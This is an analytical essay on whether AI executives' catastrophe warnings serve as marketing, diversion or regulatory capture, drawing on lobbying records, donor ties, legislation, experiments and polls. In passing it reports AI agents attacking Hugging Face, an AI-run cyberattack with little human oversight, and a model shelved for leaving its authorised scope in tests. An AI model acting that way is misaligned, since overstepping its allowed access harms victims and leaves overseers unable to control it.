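Kayser-Bril compares AI executives with cigarette executives mainly to argue that their warnings are a diversion. He writes that the EU's AI Act threatened AI companies' profits in early 2023. Some executives, including Elon Musk, then called for a pause in training new models, but none of them paused. Kayser-Bril infers that a pause may not have been their goal. He thinks Musk had used the same trick in 2013, when he promoted the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, to stop California from building a high-speed railway. When Ursula von der Leyen repeated the extinction warning in September 2023, she almost immediately went on to praise the voluntary rules that American companies had designed for themselves.

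Kayser-Bril also points out that the nuclear industry always played down its risks. He takes the contrast with AI companies as a sign of how cunning they are, but it could equally mean that admitting to catastrophic risk is bad for business and that AI executives had some other reason to do it.

His other examples have problems too. Musk signed the March 2023 letter, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not, so their failure to pause doesn't show that they are hypocrites. California has been building its railway since 2015.

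Müller and Spielkamp make another version of the argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also for AlgorithmWatch. They say that worrying about superintelligence costs a company nothing, because its profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if AI escapes control and kills everyone.

This leaves out the incidents in between. OpenAI's agents killed nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but OpenAI has been answering for it ever since. Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. A company could survive such an incident and still owe more than it can pay.

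By autumn 2026 the warnings were attracting legal attention. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his newsletter, thezvi, that California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack before suing it, and that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over hacking and loss of control. The four nonprofits that sued in November are using the executives' warnings as evidence. Neely (2026), in *Safety claims are becoming legal claims*, notes that the eight states' suits against OpenAI make a company's safety statements themselves a source of liability.

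Warnings of danger may have worked better as a diversion in Brussels in 2023 than in American courts in 2026, though the only evidence for Brussels is a sequence of events. They may also divert public debate without reducing anyone's legal risk. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk is more comfortable for Silicon Valley than talk of AI in warfare (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026).

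### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the firms they should restrain. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) reports that he predicted a different "catastrophe", in which a few companies control AI.

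LeCun repeated the charge after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with almost no human oversight and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, he said that companies like Anthropic were using questionable studies to shut out open-source competitors. LeCun had an interest of his own, because stricter rules on open models would have hurt his employer, Meta, which released them.

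The Trump administration took up the same argument. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors. That October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay calling AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*). David Sacks replied that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also called the company "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic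 of "regulatory capture"*.

In August 2026, Amodei said that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). This answer is more useful because it can be compared with the text of bills. Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt firms below a certain revenue or training budget, or cover only the most capable models.

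An exemption like that matters most to small companies. Suppose a safety rule costs every developer $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion that month, would pay about 0.015% of its revenue, while a start-up with $50 million in revenue would pay 20%. If the rule exempted firms with less than $500 million in revenue, the start-up would pay nothing.

The exemption for smaller developers does less for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If a rule requires developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, a large developer of open models can't comply, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Amodei says he wants rules that "leave room for open-weights models", but his company sells access to closed ones. In *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya calls testing above a capability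 threshold, with smaller developers exempt, "the right structure" for answering the charge of regulatory capture. It also doubts that restricting open weights would do much against attackers with the resources to train or steal a model.

Both sides tend to overlook Kahn's point that a rule can favour large firms somewhat and still be worth having. Food safety rules, for example, are probably easier for restaurant chains than for family businesses, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants.

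### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Companies whose executives warned about catastrophe mostly did not support strict rules when legislators proposed them, which suggests that the executives were not warning in order to obtain such rules. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, a year after Altman signed the statement on extinction, and argued that the federal government should handle such matters. Google and Meta also opposed the bill.

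Anthropic at first asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including removing the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Legislators made many of them, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 Anthropic endorsed the weaker SB 53 before it passed, while OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it. OpenAI wanted California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead.

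OpenAI's record therefore doesn't fit regulatory capture well. The company seems willing to give general warnings but reluctant to accept specific duties. Anthropic fits better because it supported two of the bills, but it backed one only after it had been weakened, and the other was already mild. Mint reports that the Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York. A company that weakens a bill reduces its own burden along with everyone else's, which is ordinary corporate lobbying rather than a plot against start-ups.

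A leaked federal bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 is harder to classify. It would override some state laws on AI safety and let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and poor safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal lobbying, said Anthropic has held since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz answers in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard, and that an opening offer this weak was a bad sign so late in September.

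According to Cimino, the draft also keeps state common law on liability, so injured people could still sue. That counts against the idea that the warnings are a diversion, because a company trying to escape present liability would want Congress to remove it. The proposed override of state laws would suit every large developer, including those that opposed Anthropic on SB 53.

### Four decisions and what they cost

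Four well-known episodes differ a good deal in what the companies gave up.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and withheld the full version because it feared misuse such as disinformation and spam. It released larger versions in stages and the full one that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many researchers accused it of seeking publicity. The announcement attracted a lot of attention, and OpenAI gave up very little by withholding the model because it had no commercial product to delay. Within a month of the announcement it created a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft invested $1 billion in July. Nobody has shown that the warning brought in the investment, but the advertising theory predicts this combination of a small sacrifice, a lot of attention and a danger that had not appeared by the time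 of the full release.

Corporate signatories gave up even less by signing the May 2023 statement on extinction, which was one sentence long and called for neither a law nor a pause. Many academics also signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google so that he could speak freely. The executives benefited from appearing alongside him. Hinton's signature is stronger evidence of the danger than theirs, which provide little.

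Anthropic gave up more in 2026, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that roughly 50 companies had access in May and that the White House opposed a plan to raise the number to 120. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. The restriction lost Anthropic potential sales to other customers, but it also brought enormous publicity. The White House also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve government customers. Anthropic denied this, but a shortage would give any company a reason to ration its best model.

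LeCun dismissed the alarm as "BS from self-delusion" in a post quoted in telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. This differs from his earlier accusation, since self-deluded people are at least sincere. He was responding to the security firm Aisle, which claimed that smaller, cheaper models could reproduce much of Anthropic's analysis. If Aisle is right, Anthropic exaggerated how special its model was, but the danger is more widespread than Anthropic suggested. The security expert Bruce Schneier draws that conclusion in *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* (2026). He expects other frontier models to be at most a few months behind Mythos and open-source models to be less than a year behind.

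The government's behaviour is the best evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model was more than a publicity stunt. The administration had mocked AI safety and was fighting Anthropic in court, so it had no reason to help the company advertise. Yet it judged the model a national security risk, and the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products.

In June the government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5 models. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) reports that LeCun, a critic of Anthropic, objected to that too and compared the ban to banning the printing press. The restrictions ended later that month. A company that tells officials its product is dangerous risks having them restrict it. The damage to Anthropic was limited, however. Kahn, citing Bloomberg, puts its annualized revenue at $47 billion in May and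 $65 billion by August.

In September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is poor advertising, because business customers want an agent that does what they asked, and OpenAI gave up a flagship release while preparing to sell shares. The company may still have been protecting itself, since a second Hugging Face attack would have been very expensive. A costly decision can also bring good publicity. When the Associated Press asked what OpenAI gained from its warnings, its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, cited a pause in training.

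### Donors who own part of a lab

Donors who fund safety warnings would have a conflict of interest if those warnings raised the value of their own shares. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Moskovitz transferred his stake to his charity in 2025, so he no longer profits from it personally, but the charity still benefits if Anthropic succeeds. The company's valuation has risen several-fold since then. Tallinn's current holding is harder to establish.

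Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei is a closer tie, and it is public. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky then ran, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and disclosed on the grant's web page that he was engaged to her and that her brother Dario worked at OpenAI. Disclosing a tie lets readers discount a decision but doesn't make the decision independent. Readers of Karnofsky's views on AI risk should now treat him as an employee of Anthropic.

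Some of these donors' grantees have publicly criticised Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that the donors used their grants to protect it. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published the day before the shares began trading, denies that Anthropic is a safe AI company. Its signatories include Geoffrey Irving, whose organisation, Resolution, holds Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

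The conflict may sharpen. Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* reports that all seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The group opposes Anthropic's politics, and the $43 billion in its title is mostly pledged money, meant for many causes besides AI. But if even a small part of those pledges goes to AI safety, nonprofits that criticise Anthropic will be criticising people they may hope to get grants from.

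### Warnings from people with less to gain

Mowshowitz objects to the marketing theory because he thinks companies that wanted to spread fear would not censor their own employees on existential risk. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews on that subject with current and former lab employees. Mowshowitz says such interviews tend to feature former staff because the labs discourage current staff from speaking. He describes this as mostly cultural pressure and sometimes a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic.

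He gives no documents to support his account, and Nolan reports that Anthropic employees have spoken publicly about the risks. But his account agrees with that of the former OpenAI employee who described lawyers and communications staff vetting research papers. A company might still want its chief executive to warn in general terms and its engineers to say nothing, because an engineer may describe a specific failure in one of its products. Silence among the staff therefore rules out indiscriminate fear-mongering but not carefully managed warnings.

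Resignations are stronger evidence that the warnings are not marketing. Robert O'Callahan left Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. He said he had enjoyed the work and loved his colleagues. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that September and called for a pause. A former employee may still own shares or want attention, but people are unlikely to give up a well-paid job to advertise someone else's product.

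Much of the industry also behaves as if fear were bad for sales. The investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei for turning the public against AI and so encouraging opposition to data centres. Amodei replied that the cause was a "crisis of trust", because companies had yet to deliver the benefits they promised. Curi and Caputo report that the heads of Nvidia and Microsoft are trying to build a more positive message. If frightening the public were a reliable way to sell AI, one would expect more of the industry to try it.

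### Selling the company as the safe one

A good deal of the length of the risk section in Anthropic's prospectus comes from legal habit rather than advertising. American companies must disclose such risks before selling shares, and shareholders can sue over what they leave out. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News that sprawling lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Anthropic's section is still much longer than SpaceX's, taking up 93 of 335 pages against 38 of more than 250, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. But Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and isn't known as a threat to humanity, has a risk section of 50,400 words, compared with Anthropic's 69,800, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

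Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report based on Politico, says that Anthropic also lists its public positions on safety as a risk, because they could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa trouble for employees. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, so it doesn't show that warning about extinction hurt the company.

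Other passages in the filing promote the company. Mint's report on the share sale describes a "virtuous cycle" in the filing, in which each version of Claude helps build the next, giving Anthropic a possible competitive advantage. Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic warns that models built this way could inherit flaws that are hard to detect. It therefore presents the same process to investors as both a danger and a reason to buy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told The National that Anthropic's leaders warn of self-improving AI in public and boast of it to investors in private (*Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). But the boast is in the public filing.

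The founders also tell investors that they started the company "in large part" to help the world avoid AI's dangers. *The MisAnthropic Statement* attacks that claim, accusing Anthropic of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its promises and lobbying for rules that suit it. Its signatories include people who want AI to slow down and others, such as Guillaume Verdon, who want it to speed up. Some signatories also have rival AI companies to promote. People who believe the danger is real, as Tegmark and Soares do, can still object that Anthropic's warnings misleadingly imply the company can handle it.

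The best evidence for the complaint that warnings are marketing is a promise that Anthropic withdrew. In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, which might have forced it to stop while competitors carried on. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) reports that Anthropic abandoned this unilateral commitment in the third version of the policy, in February 2026. Anthropic kept warning of danger and describing itself as careful, but gave up the part of its safety message that would have hurt its business most.

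Anthropic has since accepted a different constraint. According to Neely, an arrangement announced in October lets METR publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Six METR staff were starting work with nearly the same access as the company's own risk teams. Anthropic can still require redactions in predefined categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. The arrangement is more than a slogan because embarrassing findings could hurt Anthropic's share price, but it doesn't oblige the company to stop anything.

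Advertising is therefore the best supported of the three mechanisms, though in a narrower form than most critics propose. There is little evidence that fear of extinction makes people want AI, and some people who sell it think fear puts customers off. There is better evidence that Anthropic uses warnings to present itself as both the most advanced developer and the most responsible one. Capture has some support in the case of open-weight models, but the exemptions for small firms and the labs' opposition to strict bills count against it. Diversion has the least support, at least on legal liability. A company's marketing plans and messages to investors would test the advertising claim much better than its public statements can, and the lawsuits now under way may make some of those documents public.

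## Does talk of catastrophe push out attention to present harms?

Warnings of catastrophe could crowd out other concerns about AI even if no company planned it. Newspapers have limited space, foundations have limited budgets and legislatures can pass only so many bills. The displacement claim is that any time or money spent on extinction risk is unavailable for work on biased hiring software, surveillance, working conditions and children's safety. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, took this view and urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Britain's House of Lords thought catastrophe unlikely but possible, and said that such fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Bristow and colleagues report that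 AI ethics researchers accuse the alignment community of drawing funding and regulators' attention away from present harms, and that some alignment researchers deny that there is an imbalance.

The claim that talk of catastrophe pushes out attention to present harms assumes that total attention is fixed, which it may not be. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about AI, all on present harms. Warnings of extinction then make AI more newsworthy, and the paper runs twenty, eight about extinction and twelve about present harms. Present harms have fallen from 100% of the coverage to 60%, but they get two more stories a month than before. A critic of the warnings and a defender could each cite an accurate figure.

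Philanthropy may have grown in a similar way. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* reports that ten foundations, including MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, launched a $500 million fund in autumn 2025 to make AI serve people better. Nobody knows whether they would have done so if AI had been less prominent. Effective altruist donors might otherwise have spent their AI money on malaria or farm animals, so it isn't clear that their AI giving took any money away from research on hiring software.

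### What alarming headlines do to readers

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of catastrophe distracts the public from present harms. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines and opening lines about existential risks, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

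Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the later studies they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. If reading about extinction distracts people from immediate harms, the group that read about it should have rated those harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Effect of existential risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
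|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
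| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they ran many tests, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI somewhat more capable of causing a catastrophe. In Study 1 they also made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harms, the opposite of distraction, though Study 3 didn't clearly repeat that result. The only sign of distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall didn't recur in Study 3, but the studies differed. Half of Study 2's participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each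 kind, whereas everyone in Study 3 rated all of them. Based on its unadjusted P value, Study 3's result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but one as large as in Study 2 is unlikely, at least among Americans.

The paper's title is stronger than these results support. Hoes put it better in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

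The experiments also can't show what effect years of coverage have had. Someone filling in a rating scale can rate every danger highly, but an editor has to choose which story leads the front page. The participants read five headlines once, whereas campaigners and reporters influence which issues seem important by repeating them for years. The control group had also lived through 2023, so if that year's talk of extinction had made Americans care less about bias, it would have done so in every group, and a comparison between groups would not detect it. The experiments also didn't test regulators or funders, and the critics worry about them at least as much as about the public.

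### What company researchers leave out

The most relevant evidence about research comes from *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025). It examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. It searched titles and abstracts for words about risks that arise once people are using a product, such as misinformation, addictive features, medical advice and copyright. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' covered these risks. The companies published about eight papers on misinformation, and the universities published 53. Work on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities.

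The companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability than the universities did (16% against 12%), but they increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release.

Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and "x-risk ideology". Companies have reason to avoid findings that could put off customers or help someone sue them. Researchers worried about extinction tend to treat the model itself as the source of danger, so they pay less attention to what happens when a hospital or a lonely teenager uses it. Strauss and colleagues argue for both explanations but don't test one against the other.

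Its figures allow a rough check. The companies published 24 papers on hallucinations and other factual or coding errors, and the universities published 28, although the universities wrote more than twice as many papers overall. So the companies studied errors at about twice the universities' rate. Without those papers, the share of the companies' work that covers the listed risks drops to about 3%, compared with 5% for the universities. Customers complain about hallucinations, so a company earns money by fixing them, whereas a paper showing that its chatbot is addictive would mainly help people sue it. The pattern fits commercial interest better than a preoccupation with extinction, which gives nobody a special reason to study hallucinations.

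Philanthropic funding for safety research probably explains even less of what the companies left out, because the companies pay most of their own researchers. Donors have more influence at universities, which did somewhat more of the neglected work. But the universities also published nothing in this sample on addiction to chatbots or relationships with them. They may have lacked the data, since the companies hold the chat logs.

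Comparing companies would be more informative, because Anthropic's founders came from the safety movement while Meta has few ties to it. If Meta neglected these subjects as much as Anthropic did, ideology would be a poor explanation. But Strauss and colleagues give only combined figures for these risks. Their sample also omits some company papers, including a very widely cited one from OpenAI, and a keyword search will miss studies that use other words. The Omidyar Network, one of the project's three funders, helped launch the $500 million fund, so this research also has a donor with priorities.

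### Whether lawmakers act on both

Concern about catastrophe does not seem to have pushed present harms out of law, since the best-known government measures that address catastrophic risk mostly address both. The EU's AI Act restricts AI in areas such as hiring and credit, and puts safety duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. President Biden's 2023 order, which RAND helped draft, warned of fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation as well as risks to national security, according to CJR. Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy* says that both the ethics and safety camps supported the two measures. Its author counts himself a member of the safety community, so he has a reason to stress the common ground.

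California is a closer test because one governor decided on several bills in the same season. In autumn 2025 Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, on catastrophic risk, and SB 243, which makes companion chatbots regularly remind users that they are not human. He vetoed AB 1064, a stricter child-safety bill that critics called far too broad, and SB 7, which would have regulated automated decisions about workers. He seems to prefer mild bills of either kind. A supporter of the displacement claim could say SB 53 let him look tough on AI while he rejected protections for children and employees, but a year earlier he had also vetoed SB 1047, the strict bill on catastrophic risk, and signed no equivalent in its place.

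Elsewhere in America, laws on present harms are common. A Senate Commerce Committee document on the failed ten-year ban on state AI laws lists the kinds of law the ban would have blocked, including laws on deepfakes in political advertising, AI-generated sexual images, automated decisions and governments' own use of AI. States that pass many laws may just favor regulation, so this doesn't prove that talk of catastrophe didn't set back other causes at all, but it does mean the setback can't have been very large.

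Industry lobbying is a more direct explanation when such laws fail. The cost of complying with rules on hiring software gives people a reason to postpone them that fear of extinction does not. The 2024 Transformer article reports that a trade association appeared to lead a successful campaign against Connecticut's AI bill, and that two-thirds of the meetings that members of the European Parliament held about AI in 2023 were with industry. EU lawmakers have since delayed and trimmed parts of the AI Act.

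A company can also use present harms to divert attention from catastrophe. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, argued for concentrating on "current problems", such as detecting AI-generated content, rather than "speculative future risks".

### A bargain that safety groups refused

Present harms could also lose out through a political deal. In autumn 2025 Anton Leicht and Dean Ball, another AI policy writer, urged safety advocates to accept a broad federal override of state AI laws in return for federal rules on frontier models. Unions and child-safety groups would have lost state protections so that the safety field could get those rules. Shakeel Hashim, Transformer's editor, called this "a terrible idea". He wrote that it would confirm critics' view of the field as conniving and close to industry, and that no other group would trust the field afterwards. He preferred an override limited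 to the frontier risks that the federal rules covered.

The Great American AI Act, the draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, offered a narrower version of the bargain in June 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes what the safety side would have gained. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes such as an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight. Independent auditors would check compliance every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day.

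In return, states would lose the power for three years to regulate how companies develop AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that, according to a document from Trahan's office, the laws overridden would include a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarking. States could still regulate how people use AI, which the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) says covers hiring, housing, health care and chatbots. So the draft threatened laws on present harms less than a broad override would have.

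Safety groups rejected it anyway. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but told Roll Call that it didn't justify overriding the states. If these groups cared only about catastrophe, at least some of them would probably have accepted the offer. But they may have refused because they expected a better one later, as Leicht suspects.

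### The advertisements against Trahan

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group partly funded by Coefficient Giving, fought the bill almost entirely by pointing to present harms. It released two advertisements in Massachusetts a few days before the draft appeared, when Trahan had said only that she was working on an override. MASSterList, a Massachusetts politics newsletter, describes both advertisements and reports six-figure spending.

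"Protect Our Rights" opens with footage of civil rights demonstrations in the 1960s. It warns that "AI oligarchs" want to roll those rights back, shows a headline about discrimination at work, and accuses Trahan of "taking their side". The other video, set to "Amazing Grace", shows headlines about a suicide, a chatbot that hinted a child should kill his parents, and a school shooting, then asks viewers to call Trahan. Neither video mentions that the same bill would require AI companies to undergo safety audits.

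There is a good case that this was ordinary coalition-building. ARI's president, the former congressman Brad Carson, said openly that the aim was "mobilizing a broad coalition", according to MacKenzie's *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption*, written for the group. Its petition partners included Public Citizen, Demand Progress and local chapters of the progressive network Indivisible, and more than 4,000 people had signed. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) announced a letter from unions, consumer groups and others who said that states were the only enforcers protecting the public from AI. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that more than 200 state legislators, almost evenly split between the parties, also asked Congress to drop the override. Few of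 these groups and legislators needed a safety donor to persuade them to defend state law. ARI may also care about both catastrophic and present harms, as many people do.

The opposing case is that voters never learned why ARI was fighting. Leicht complains that the campaign was "silent on the safety merits". He says the leading safety groups had decided that public concern would win them a better law if they waited. They had also joined an alliance too broad to accept any trade for narrow AI safety rules. A mother in Lowell who saw the advertisement about suicide would have thought the dispute was over chatbots and children, but if Leicht is right about the strategy, it was also about when to make a deal on frontier models.

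ARI's motives are hard to establish from outside, but viewers can check its claims. Trahan's draft explicitly left states their general laws and their powers over how people use AI, which would cover most workplace discrimination. Carson conceded in the Boston Globe that the bill "does not ban every state AI law" and that its sponsors were right about many of the rules it preserved, but he argued that this wasn't enough to protect the public. He has a point about harms that begin in a chatbot's design, because courts might treat a state rule on design as a rule on development. But ARI's accusation that Trahan had sided with oligarchs against civil rights goes well beyond that point and is inaccurate.

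ARI's motive would be easier to judge from its work on an issue that involves only one of the two causes. For example, if it spent heavily to defend a state law on hiring software that had no connection to frontier models, that would suggest a sincere interest in present harms.

### Whether to open with extinction

Other safety groups have also moved towards concerns their allies share. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute gathered support from labour unions and a conservative think tank for a declaration whose priorities included "Keeping Humans In Charge" and accountability for AI companies. Its head of communications, Ben Cumming, boasted to The Philadelphia Inquirer that it had brought together figures as different as Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders. The newspaper noted that the new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

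Some people who want stronger AI governance think extinction is a bad way to start the conversation. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built around existential risk have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find nothing in the story that relates to their lives. They argue that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health, and report that message tests with 1,063 respondents supported this.

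This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, whose participants became slightly more inclined to believe in catastrophe after reading about it. A person can believe a danger is real and still not go to a meeting about it. Trippenbach and colleagues' advice may need retesting, because they published it in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face attack gave campaigners a real incident to talk about.

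The case for mentioning extinction early is that the opening message affects which laws people ask for. Parents who join a campaign because of chatbots may be satisfied with SB 243's reminders, which would not stop an AI agent from breaking out of a test environment. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes early signs of this. It calls traditional safety concerns "a very junior partner" in the coalition against AI, and criticises a US moratorium bill for not discussing how to reach an international treaty. A treaty matters much more to people who fear extinction, since other countries could build the dangerous system, than to people who object to AI taking jobs in Ohio.

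In 2025, Leicht warned the field in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that it was "summoning spirits it cannot control". He expects concerns about child safety and labour to overwhelm concerns about frontier safety as AI becomes a bigger political issue. Hashim largely agrees with the forecast but thinks it makes allies more necessary. If they are right, the safety field's concerns are more likely to be pushed out than those of its critics.

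## Has public concern about AI been manufactured?

Polls can test David Sacks's claim that "propaganda money" turned Americans against AI. If campaigns manufactured the concern, it should have risen after they began, risen most among people who saw them, and stayed lower in places they didn't reach. These checks can't show whether the concern is justified.

### The trend since 2021

Polls measure change reliably only when the pollster repeats the same question. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the longest such series, on whether AI's growing use in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) tracks whether people think AI does more harm than good. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes a similar question about people's own daily lives,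 and Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives Quinnipiac's earlier results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports how worried registered voters are. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos question about AI's effect on society.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
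|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events | | ChatGPT appears (November) | Pause letter and extinction statement | | Paid video campaigns grow; Leading the Future starts (August) | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face (July) |
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% (June) |
| Gallup: more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good in daily life | – | – | – | – | 44% (April) | 55% (March), 53% (September) |
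| Fox News: extremely or very worried | – | – | 56% | – | 63% (December) | – |
| Reuters/Ipsos: negative effect on society | – | – | – | – | – | 36% (August), 39% (September) |

Dashes mark years for which the cited articles give no figure. The Fox figure for 2023 and the Quinnipiac figure for 2025 are each the later result minus the reported rise.

The biggest jump in public concern is the 14-point rise Pew measured between 2022 and 2023. ControlAI's sponsored videos and the Future of Life Institute's creator grants came about two years later, and Pew's figure was the same in June 2026 as in 2023. Lobbying spending started earlier than the videos and grants. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* counts nearly $300 million in AI lobbying fees since the start of 2023. But technology companies led that spending, and lobbyists talk to officials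 more than to the public.

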